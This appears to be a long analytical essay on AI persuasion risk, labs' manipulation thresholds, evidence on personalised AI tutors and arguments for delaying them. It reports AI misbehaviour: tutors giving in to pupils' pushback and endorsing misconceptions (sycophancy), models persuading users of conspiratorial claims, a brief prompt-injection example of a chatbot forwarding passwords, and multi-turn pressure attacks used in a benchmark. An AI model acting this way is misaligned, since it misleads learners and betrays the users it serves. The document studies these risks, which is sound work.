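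Critics can see and answer a television broadcast because its millions of viewers all see the same thing, but nobody can answer a million private conversations that all differ. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the worry that cheap, personalised persuasion could help terrorist groups to recruit or political campaigns to target hundreds of thousands of people. It also reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade people of controversial and conspiratorial claims nearly every time when asked, though they tried less often on unambiguously harmful topics. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

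Scale also helps prevent harm, because a company that finds a fault in its model's behaviour can correct it for every user with one update. An education ministry can't do that with teachers. Success at manipulation also may not carry over between subjects. King reports that models' success at manipulating people in one area didn't predict their success in others, and that they were least successful on health.

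### User models that protect the user

Some writers agree that deep user models are powerful and conclude that people need one working for them. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusts herself to recognise phone scams, so she leaves her voicemail full and has her daughter screen her calls. Gwern expects AI to put everyone in her position soon, and proposes a "guardian angel", a language model trained continually on one person until it shares that person's values. It would screen messages, act on its user's behalf, and ask the user whenever it was unsure what they would want.

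Gwern argues that a model that had only ever acted for one person would also be harder to hijack. An ordinary chatbot serves anybody, so it may obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email, such as one to forward the user's passwords. The single-user model would have reason to reject the request as absurd. Gwern has founded a company to build these systems and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

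Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes tools called "angels-on-the-shoulder". One watches for signs that someone is tired, rushed or upset and about to do something they may regret, such as sending an angry email. Depending on the risk, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. Another keeps an encrypted, locally stored "psychological map" of its user. Forethought wants these tools to aim for what people will endorse later rather than what they want in the moment, which is close to the endorsement test for manipulation.

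The note also warns of "fallen angels", close relatives of these tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A system that can tell when someone is too tired to decide well could tell them to wait until morning, or it could ask for a decision straight away, as the car seller did. Storing the psychological map locally makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop a company from designing the tool to serve advertisers. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a danger even for a system that works in its user's interest. If it tries to satisfy someone's values, others can try to manipulate it by threatening what that person values.

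A protective assistant would need a better user model than today's chatbots have, so these proposals don't undermine the argument for testing, but they do affect which conditions make sense. A limit on how much a system may know about its user would rule out Forethought's tools along with the fallen angels. Rules about who controls the user model, what they may use it for and which behaviour is rewarded in training would still allow those tools.

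### What Google tests for

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current wording comes from version 3.1, published in April 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that this was still the newest edition five months later. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

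Before releasing a model that had reached the threshold, Google would have to develop and test safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. It also recommends better protection against theft of the model's weights, but not the most expensive protection, because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other threats and thinks society can defend itself.

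The threshold covers only severe harm. Google has also set lower levels for weapons and misalignment, to catch significant harm that isn't severe, but it has set none for manipulation. A chatbot that gave bad advice to 2% of its users, as Williams and colleagues' model did, might therefore never reach a level that requires action under this part of the framework.

King describes the research behind Google's tests, nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured participants' attitudes and randomly assigned each person to a model or to a comparison without AI. They then measured attitudes again, along with behaviour in simulated investments or choices between dietary supplements. Models explicitly instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics the most.

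Gemini 3 Pro reached neither the threshold nor the alert level that Google sets just below it. The newer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on harmful manipulation, which covers testing by independent outsiders. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outside testing partly meets this objection because the testers can report what they find, but under the framework Google still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

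### OpenAI, the EU and the UK

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber attacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and left it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with its AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Unlike Google's framework, the code mentions personalised targeting. It also highlights influence that builds over several turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect.

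The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run experiments on persuasion, and its researchers worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' study. That study compared conversations with and without personal information, so it came closer than Google's threshold does to measuring what a user model contributes to persuasion.

None of these institutions has set a threshold for user modelling itself. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives part of the reason. It distinguishes harm to someone's ability to reason from the harm that results, such as lost money, and the framework concentrates on the latter. This avoids penalising a tutor for understanding its pupils. But people recruited for an experiment have no long history with the model, so a test of resulting harm could miss any influence a memory feature adds after release.

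A developer could measure how much better a new model predicts individuals when it has their history than when it knows only their group. If the difference were much larger than it was for the previous model, that would be a good reason to repeat the manipulation tests with people who had agreed to let the model use months of their conversations, though it wouldn't show that the new model was dangerous.

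## What a personalised tutor needs to know about a student, and what it achieves

A tutor needs far less information to correct Maya's mistake about fractions than a chatbot with a memory could collect about her in a few months. Trials so far give some support to keeping a small record of what a pupil can do, but they have hardly tested whether knowing more about the pupil helps.

### Five steps with Maya

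Suppose Maya tells a tutor built on a language model that 1/8 is more than 1/4. The tutor has to work out why. She may think a larger denominator makes a larger fraction, or she may have misread the question and picked the smaller fraction. Asking her which is larger out of 1/3 and 1/5 wouldn't help, because she would say 1/5 either way. Asking about 3/8 and 1/4 would distinguish the two explanations, because comparing denominators leads to 3/8 and the misreading leads to 1/4. To think of that question, the tutor has to know about fractions and the mistakes children make with them.

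A tutor finds it harder to diagnose a mistake when the student says little. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, had adults write equations for the fencing around a yard, some of them with help from an AI tutor. One problem had a 10-foot gate in one side, and one participant left out that whole side. The participant explained why only after the tutor had asked two questions, saying "we don't need that side". The tutor could then ask whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant corrected the equation.

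Once the tutor has a diagnosis, it can test it by predicting Maya's next error and asking her the question that should produce it. It then needs a hint that helps her without doing the work for her. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor to choose such replies. They generated several possible replies, used a student model to predict how likely the student was to answer correctly after each one, and had GPT-4o mark the replies against a list of good teaching practices. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the results. Predicted success would be a poor guide by itself, because the surest way to raise it is to tell Maya the answer.

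The tutor also has to notice whether a student is getting fed up. If she types "idk" three times while working on fractions, she may be stuck, bored or hungry. The tutor can ask her, or try an easier pair of fractions and see what happens. The next week, it should remember which mistake she made and what got her past it, then test her again, because its record of her may be out of date.

| Step | Knowledge of fractions | Maya's beliefs about fractions | Personality, mood or home life |
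|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the misconception | Needed | This is what the tutor is looking for | Not needed |
| Predict the next error | Needed | Needed | Rarely needed |
| Choose a hint | Needed | Needed | Sometimes useful |
| Judge frustration | Helps | Helps | Current mood needed |
| Remember next week | Helps | Needed | Optional |

A tutor clearly needs personal information only to judge a student's frustration, and most of the evidence for that is in the current conversation. Storing more creates a risk of inappropriate disclosure. Farhana and colleagues cite a test of AI memory in which GPT-5's rate of inappropriate disclosures rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as it carried out more tasks. Models could identify the relevant area of someone's life but not which details the task required. A tutor with a note that Maya's parents were separating might mention it in a report on her homework.

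### From Harvard to Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that human tutoring raises test scores by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, so software that achieved even part of this gain would be valuable.

The best-known result for an AI tutor comes from a trial that Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran with 194 students in a Harvard physics course (Harvard University, 2024). Each student took one lesson in class and another with the AI tutor, in random order. In class, students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer, rather than listening to a traditional lecture. They still learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to a test taken immediately afterwards. *AI Tutors*, by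 Bailey and Warner, reports that students spent a median of 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson, compared with 60 in class.

The trial compared two complete ways of teaching, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting to individuals. The tutor let students work at their own pace. It also had good material. KQED reported that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. A tutor could do all of this without knowing anything about a student beyond the current conversation.

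Results in ordinary schools have been more modest. In 2023, Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

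Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) per year. This average includes pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. The estimated gain from a full year of participation in the second year was 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Neither figure measures the effect of the AI tutor alone, and both are close to what earlier research found for Khan Academy's exercises without the tutor.

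Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it.

Khan has said much the same. In the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he calls Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students and compares it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom waiting for pupils to come over. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he maintains that it worked as designed for those who engaged with it. Even if it did, pupils who ask for help probably differ from those who don't, so we can't tell from their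 results whether the tutor would help everyone else. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take a more active part when pupils practise.

### The wider evidence

Few studies of AI in schools can show what caused what. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a November review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies looked at pupils using AI in American schools.

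*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students in these studies generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The AI Hub for Education's March edition had warned that gains could shrink or disappear when students took a test without AI. In a trial in Turkey, for example, Bailey and Warner report that access to GPT-4 improved students' maths during practice by 48% to 127%, but that results fell by 17% once students lost access. Safeguards in a tutoring version largely prevented the harm, but Asher and colleagues report that students who used that version learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

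Combining many studies doesn't help if most of them are weak. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit that found serious flaws in research summaries, all of which had reached favourable conclusions about AI in education. But the economist David Deming wrote in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) that reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised, had given him some cause for optimism.

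### Changing only the personalisation

A tutor can be effective without having a detailed student model, so the most useful trials keep the tutor the same and change only how it adapts. Asher and colleagues came close to this with the fencing problems. They randomly assigned 400 adults to one of four kinds of feedback:

1. The correct answer.
2. The correct answer with a standard explanation and a diagram.
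3. The same, plus two or three sentences from a language model about the person's own error.
4. A conversation in which the model asked questions until the person found the answer or reached a limit.

The personalised explanations worked no better than the standard ones, and explanations didn't reliably work better than the correct answer alone. People who had conversations with the tutor resolved 131 of their 206 errors in them and scored 0.24 SD higher on similar problems than people who got explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, though the tutor had no record of their personality or mood.

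These results are less decisive than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of conversation runs from almost zero to about 0.48 SD, and the conversations took nearly twice as long as the explanations. There was no benefit on two other kinds of problem. The finding about personalised explanations is also weak evidence of no effect, because there were only 100 people in each of the groups being compared. By the rule of thumb used earlier for persuasion experiments, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about

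δ ≈ √(16 / 100) = 0.4 SD

Detecting a benefit of 0.15 SD would take about 710 people per group.

A benefit of that size did appear in a larger trial. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. Everyone had the same chatbot. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. Its student model had three parts: how well the student performed at the start, the highest level the student could reach, and how fast the student learned. It worked as follows:

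1. Make a first guess from a survey and the student's work in earlier modules.
2. After each problem, use a language model to estimate how many serious attempts the student made and how good the conversation with the chatbot was. Update the guess.
3. Simulate many possible sequences of further problems and find the one that should lead to the best performance.
4. Give the student the first problem in that sequence, then repeat from step 2.

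Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which records only right and wrong answers, would have worked poorly here because students rarely get code right the first time. But the algorithm's three-part model can't represent a belief like Maya's about denominators, so the gain didn't depend on representing anyone's misconceptions.

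The personalised group also practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, according to The Hechinger Report. Chung and colleagues think the personalised sequences worked by keeping students engaged. If so, another way of getting students to practise for twice as long might have worked as well. The students had also volunteered for a course that could help them get into university, so they were probably more motivated than the pupils in Tennessee.

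Khan Academy has tested giving Khanmigo more information about a pupil's work. When Khanmigo was given a summary of the pupil's recent right and wrong answers, the share of pupils who got the next question right rose by 3.4%, across 608,000 conversations. Giving it a list of earlier skills the pupil hadn't mastered, and having it offer a review of them, raised that share by 2.7% across 1.36 million conversations. For Maya, the summary might show that she had missed four comparisons out of five, and the list might show that she had never learned to place fractions on a number line.

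Khan Academy was testing its own product, and it ran about 20 tests. It adopts a change when it calculates at least a 95% chance of an improvement, so about one useless change in 20 could pass by luck. These two results passed with 97.5% and 98.5%. A bigger problem is that students can answer the next question correctly without having learned the material. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly gave some students an AI tutor and found that it improved their answers to the next question, but a week later the benefit was small and uncertain.

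All the information that helped in these trials concerned what students could do and how they worked. None of the trials tested whether a tutor taught better when given facts about a student's personality or home life. There is therefore some evidence for a narrow student model, but almost none for or against a broad one.

### Giving the answer away, and giving in

A tutor can also do harm while being polite and factually correct. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A good tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to see what happens, while a bad one says x is 5 and writes out the solution, leaving the student nothing to do.

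The SafeTutors benchmark covers 11 kinds of harm in maths, physics and chemistry tutoring, from doing the student's thinking to encouraging emotional attachment. Of the 11 language models tested, ten had open weights. The average rate of "pedagogical harm" was 17.7% when the student sent a single message and 77.8% in longer conversations. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

Hazra and colleagues wrote the long conversations using a technique for attacking chatbots, in which each message pushes a little harder towards a bad reply. Length and pressure therefore rose together, and the increase in bad replies doesn't mean that ordinary lessons go wrong three-quarters of the time. But pupils who want to finish their homework also push for answers, and a developer who tested only single messages would miss what happens when they do.

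Pupils may also push back when a tutor tells them they are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether tutors stand by the correction. They built 360 sets of short conversations in which a student states a misconception, the tutor replies and the student objects. The student might use advanced terms that don't apply (such as mentioning binary numbers to defend 1 + 1 = 10 in a primary school lesson), say that the claim is in their notes, or beg the tutor not to say they are wrong. The table shows how often two models withdrew or blurred a correction after the student objected.

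| How the student objects | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms that don't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told they're wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Overall, the tutors gave in 14.1% of the time, but the true figure may be higher. Two language models judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci checked a sample of the cases where the judges agreed. They overturned 10 of 98 verdicts that the tutor had done well. If the same proportion held for all such verdicts, the overall rate would be above 20%. One of the judges was GPT-5.2, which never marked its own replies as sycophantic.

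Softening a correction may sometimes be good teaching, because a pupil who feels humiliated may stop trying. Kasneci and Kasneci agree that a tutor should be tactful and follow a teacher's conventions. They count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs the misconception after the student has applied pressure. Telling Maya "lots of people think that, so let's cut up a cake" would pass, but "you could look at it that way" would not. They haven't shown that failing replies leave students with lasting misconceptions, and newer models may do better.

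These conversations lasted two exchanges and involved no memory. A tutor that stored "Maya gets upset when corrected" could use the note to correct her more gently, or could start giving in before she objected. Since memory made several chatbots more sycophantic in other settings, a developer would need to test which it does before letting a tutor keep notes on a child's temperament.

### What delay would cost

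If personalised tutors work, keeping them out of schools harms pupils too. Bailey argued in 2024 that American pupils couldn't wait, because they had recovered only a third of the maths learning and a quarter of the reading they lost in the pandemic. Warner replied that people had promised teaching machines since the 1920s and that IBM had spent five years on personalised learning before giving up in 2017. How much pupils lose by waiting depends on which of them is right and on what exactly is delayed.

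Let N be what pupils gain from a tutor with a narrow student model, covering only the subject and their work in it, and F what they gain from one that also knows their personality, moods and home life. Measure both against the same tutor with no student model. Then

cost of delaying all personalised tutors = F

cost of delaying only the broader ones = F − N

share of the benefit that a narrow model keeps = N / F

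The Taipei trial puts N, the gain from a tutor with a narrow model of the student, at roughly 0.15 SD, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. None of the trials measured F, the gain when the model also includes personal details. If F were 0.20 SD, a narrow model would keep three-quarters of the benefit, and if F were 0.30 SD, it would keep half. If personal details added nothing, a narrow model would keep all the benefit. By contrast, delaying Khanmigo itself would have made little difference to the pupils in Tennessee, provided they had kept the exercises.

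A general delay would probably hurt pupils with little other help the most. In Taipei, beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python, and students from less elite schools also appeared to benefit more. In Ghana, a WhatsApp maths tutor called Rori produced gains of about 0.36 standard deviations across 11 schools with two sessions a week. Bailey puts its cost at $5 per student.

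A narrow model of the pupil is also enough to start a useful conversation. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. A chat opened when a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception. Google's LearnLM drafted the replies, and human tutors approved or edited them. Pupils taught this way did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone.

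The best argument for a broader model is that it might motivate students. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether students would have used Khanmigo more if it had been more active or had remembered them. A tutor that knew Maya was shy, or that she gave up easily on Friday afternoons, might get her to answer one more question. Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped to pioneer computer tutors, is trying another approach, in which AI alerts a remote human tutor when a student starts to lose focus. The software then only has to detect that Maya has stopped working, and the tutor can find out why.

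## The argument for slowing the deployment of personalised tutors

There is little overlap between the people who want to slow the spread of AI tutors and those who worry about what the tutors infer about pupils. Anyone arguing that schools should wait because tutors model pupils' minds has to combine the work of several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument.

The philosophers Tollon and Wieczorek make the clearest call for delay. In *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek*, they told a UK parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the government should resist pressure to deploy AI tutors at scale before evidence justifies it. Their main reason is that teaching depends on a relationship between a child and an adult who knows and cares about that child. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Tutor and Butcher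 (2026) also want researchers to study conversational tutors before schools use them widely, because they fear that children will become attached to the tutors or be harmed by them.

Other writers address user models more directly but ask for less. Fadel, in *Some Student Data Should Never Become Digital*, objects to lasting psychological records of children but accepts AI tutoring. In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, the education writer Zak Stein asked for limits on how developers design tutors. Mishra makes the most direct connection between theory of mind and schools in *Mind Games* (2024), arguing that systems able to predict what people believe can also manipulate them and that schools should teach pupils about this.

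Together, they supply most of the following argument:

1. A tutor gathers an unusually rich record of how one child reasons and goes wrong (Fadel's concern).
2. Children trust the tutor and can't easily judge its influence (Stein's).
3. The exposure lasts for years (also Stein's).
4. A later owner or a later model could use the record for something else (Fadel's again).
5. Harm would appear late and be hard to undo, so waiting has value. Stein makes the first half of this point, and Tollon and Wieczorek the second.
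6. Lesser measures would not be enough. The argument needs this premise, but Fadel and Stein both propose lesser measures.

### What a tutor records

Fadel developed his concerns in a paper with Angelina Deniaga, a Harvard student. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, summarises the paper in *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*. A tutor can record every hesitation, mistake and abandoned problem. It may infer that a pupil is anxious from slow replies, changed answers and topics she avoids, without asking her. Many platforms also take in personality tests and details of pupils' friends and family circumstances. Arizona State University's *The fight to protect student data in the age of AI* reports research in which click patterns on learning platforms revealed pupils' age, gender or learning differences.

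This record also makes the idea of an AI tutor attractive. Daniel Barcay, who hosts a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, wants to believe in a patient tutor that watches every mistake and learns how to teach each person.

Human teachers also model their pupils, and few people object. Fadel replies that a note in a teacher's notebook is hard to search, copy, sell or combine with other data, and that it stays tied to the teacher's judgement. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of record differently. It is a weaker reason to treat the modelling itself differently, since a teacher who has decided that Maya is lazy can do her a lot of harm without a database.

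A detailed record of a student may also produce a poor model of them. Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl who stumbled over the word "usually" while using Amira, a reading tutor. Amira had her repeat the word and spend time defining it. Her mother said the girl knew what it meant but hadn't managed to decode it. This is one family's experience, but it fits the finding that digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers predicted that person only slightly better than a few demographic facts did.

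An inaccurate model of Maya would make a tutor worse at manipulating her, but it would make another of Deniaga and Fadel's concerns more serious. They warn of the "prescribed child", whose label at age nine shapes teachers' expectations, admissions decisions and the child's self-image for years. Suppose Maya abandons problems on Friday afternoons, and a tutor records that she lacks persistence. If her next teacher reads this and gives her easier work, the label has harmed her even though the tutor hasn't persuaded her of anything.

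### Trust without understanding

Stein told The Jim Rutt Show that children learn from adults who take responsibility for them and whom both sides recognise as more skilled. A chatbot that seems attentive could gain the same authority without taking responsibility. Young children are especially likely to treat objects as people, and Stein thinks developers should protect them from machines that encourage this. Stein also worries that a company could experiment on learners who think they are just getting help. Khan Academy has run such experiments on Khanmigo, though its aim was to improve pupils' answers.

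People can trust a machine that doesn't understand them. The show's host, Jim Rutt, brought up ELIZA, a program of a few hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a therapist by asking simple, open-ended questions, and people confided in it even though it had nothing that would count as a user model. Children's trust is therefore as much a reason to limit how human a tutor seems as to limit how much information it has about them.

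There is little research on how such trust develops. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports, in which only about 5% of the research looked at how AI affects attachment and how relationships form. Tutor and Butcher cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT in which people who used a chatbot heavily were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants were adults who largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

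Evidence from Estonia suggests that students can get into the habit of asking an AI first without becoming attached to it. The country gave students in the last two years of secondary school a version of ChatGPT designed to support reasoning instead of just supplying answers. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) reports that, after a year, many students said they took questions to the AI before their teachers, and so talked to their teachers less. Yet the AI's "net promoter score", the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was −27.5.

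Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the largest experiments, which is one objection to premise 2. But none of those experiments followed a child who had used the same tutor for three years, from age seven to ten, so the small effect may not apply to such a child.

### Hundreds of hours

A pupil who spent half an hour with a tutor on each of 180 school days would spend 90 hours a year with it, or 540 hours over six years. Current use is far lower. Susanna Loeb of Stanford says "the take-up is very low" for tools such as Amira and Khanmigo, according to Stanford SCALE. Pupils who ignore a tutor get little exposure to it, so Premise 3 applies mainly to tutors that work better than today's.

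Pupils can also turn to general chatbots. Adeloju (2026), in *Designing AI responsibly for youth starts with systems design*, writes that for most children a chatbot is no longer a novelty and already helps with homework. If a school delays its tutor, some of its pupils will ask a chatbot at home instead, where no teacher sees the conversation and the product may have a memory. Let t be the risk from an hour with the school's tutor, g the risk from an hour with a general chatbot, and c the share of the lost tutoring hours that pupils replace with chatbot hours. Then delay reduces the total risk only if

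t > c × g

If pupils replace 30% of the lost tutor hours with a chatbot, delay increases the total risk once the chatbot is more than about 3.3 times as risky per hour as the tutor. Nobody has measured these quantities, and they probably differ between a six-year-old and a teenager. The formula also leaves out a disadvantage of the school's tutor, since a pupil can close a chatbot but may not be free to refuse an assigned lesson.

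### When the company is sold

When a company collapses, its users' conversations can be put up for sale. Character.AI, which offers chats with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its users had told its characters things they might not have told a friend. The following month, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of these chats.

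In early December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

This is good evidence for premise 4. People who trusted one company with their conversations can find that another company has them. But the exception for minors is the kind of lesser measure dismissed in premise 6, and it should work better for a tutor than for Character.AI, because a school knows how old its pupils are, while teenagers can lie to a companion app about their age.

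Brookings reports that the Los Angeles school district abandoned an AI assistant two years ago, shortly before its planned launch, after its maker went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about the safety of students' data. CoSN advises schools to ask every supplier what would happen to its inferences about pupils if the company merged, closed or was sold.

Deniaga and Fadel warn that encryption may not protect the records permanently, because thieves could copy them now and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption. They expect that to happen between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s. Maya is ten in 2026, so she would be about 19 in 2035.

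A new owner could also leave Maya's record alone and change the tutor. If the old owner trained it to improve her test results and the new one trains it to keep her online, the tutor could use the note that she gives up easily on Fridays to keep her online. Deleting the note would help, but the tutor could collect the same information again the next day. Schools would therefore need some control over what the tutor's training rewards as well as its records.

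### What waiting would teach

Stein expects the harm from replacing human attention to show only when it is too late, and compares it to radiation, which people can't see without instruments. Tollon and Wieczorek argue that if an intervention damages children's sense of self or capacity for relationships, it can't easily be undone once it is normal. They also complain that schools adopt AI tutors on weaker evidence than they would demand for a new curriculum.

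Experience with earlier technologies in schools gives this argument some support. According to Tutor and Butcher, Google began to court American state schools in 2011, and by 2017 more than half of the country's pupils were using its classroom apps. Schools can reverse course, since thirty states now ban phones for the whole school day. But the state senator Jabari Brisport said at a press conference that when New York's phone ban passed last year, there was already more than a decade of research on the harm phones do. The ban can't make up for what pupils lost in those years.

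The value of waiting can be written as a simple test. Delaying tutors for a year is worthwhile if

q × d × L > B

where q is the chance that tutors do serious, lasting harm, d is the chance that a year of research would reveal this in time, L is the loss that the discovery would prevent, and B is the benefit that pupils miss by waiting. Suppose q is 5% and L is 100 times B. If d is 50%, the expected gain is 2.5 times the cost, and schools should wait. If d is 10%, the gain is only half the cost.

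The argument therefore depends heavily on d, and premise 5, which is meant to support it, also weakens it. Harm that takes ten years to appear won't show up in a one-year study, and no study will find it if no children use the tutor. A useful delay would let a small group of volunteers use tutors while researchers follow them for years and watch for early signs of harm, such as pupils asking their teachers fewer questions. Tollon and Wieczorek want trials to cover pupils' social development, relationships with teachers and view of themselves as learners, none of which a maths test measures.

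Slowing deployment may most hurt the pupils who have the least help. Bridget Phillipson, the UK education secretary, hopes that AI tutors will extend individual support beyond "the lucky few". Rutt similarly argued to Stein that software can copy excellent teaching at almost no cost, and that pupils with poor teachers would gain the most. Tollon and Wieczorek answer that wealthy families pay for the sustained attention of an educated adult. They say that giving poorer children a machine would leave the causes of their disadvantage in place, and that governments should spend the money on teachers and counsellors.

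Tollon and Wieczorek's answer is strongest in countries that could afford those teachers. In Ghana, the price of the WhatsApp tutor would buy very little of a teacher's time. They also go too far in saying there is no evidence that AI benefits learning. The trial in Taipei found some, though only for a tutor with a narrow student model.

### Would less than a delay be enough?

Fadel's alternative is to decide in advance what a tutor may infer. The table condenses Deniaga and Fadel's proposal.

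| What the tutor infers | Allowed? | How long it may keep the record |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the subject | Yes | Until five years after enrolment ends |
| Engagement in lessons | Yes | 12 to 24 months |
| Learning style | With conditions | 36 months, with a yearly review |
| Cognitive difficulties | Restricted | One session, unless there is clinical consent |
| Emotions, personality or anxiety | No | Not at all (a teacher may make notes on paper) |

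Under these rules, a tutor may know that Maya hasn't mastered fractions but may not infer that she is anxious or impulsive. Tutor and Butcher would allow only a narrower chatbot, trained solely on algebra and limited to asking and answering algebra questions, and only as a last resort.

A limit like this fits the evidence on learning, since the information that helped in trials was about pupils' work. But it would be hard to enforce inside a language model. Deniaga and Fadel want the system's design to make forbidden inferences impossible, but language models represent traits of their users without being told to, and researchers can't reliably remove these representations. A school could realistically forbid a tutor to store such inferences and test whether its lessons change when a pupil seems anxious, but it couldn't yet be sure that the model never forms them.

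Engagement is also hard to distinguish from emotion. If Maya types "idk" three times and the tutor switches to an easier question, it could be responding to her lack of progress or to her frustration, and the reply may be the same either way. Even a record that covered only her maths would be enough for the shop that misled her about its discount.

Schools could delete records each term, so the data they still held would be less valuable to a thief or a buyer. Fadel would keep progress data much longer, but a tutor that uses knowledge tracing could rebuild most of it from a few answers on each topic. Maya's old record might be wrong by September anyway. Deletion is much less effective if the company has already used her conversations to train a model.

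Parents, teachers and pupils could also see and correct the records. Farhana and colleagues cite research in which users minded a system making inferences about them less than they minded those inferences being wrong or shared unexpectedly. The users also wanted detailed control over what a system infers, stores and shares. Maya is unlikely to check her own record, but her teacher could delete "lacks persistence". People can correct written notes this way, but not whatever the model represents in its activations during a lesson.

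A ban on commercial reuse would address the danger of a sale most directly, but only if somebody checks that companies obey it. Brookings reports that before Utah restricted AI and screens in schools, an audit there found that half of the educational products it examined broke their student privacy agreements.

Other rules deal with attachment, and a tutor could meet all of them while still keeping a detailed model of the student. Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports that, under the UK's standards for educational AI, developers should not make products that imply emotions or personhood. China forbids services that simulate intimate relationships with minors. The Alberta Teachers' Association wants the province's schools to keep out products that simulate friendship or counselling.

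The last alternative, independent tests before wide release, also delays deployment. Unlike a moratorium, this delay ends when a product passes, and a product that keeps failing never reaches the classroom. Tollon and Wieczorek's demand for evidence before large-scale use is similar. A test could compare the tutor with and without its student model, check what it stores, and see whether it starts to flatter pupils or keep them talking as it learns more about them.

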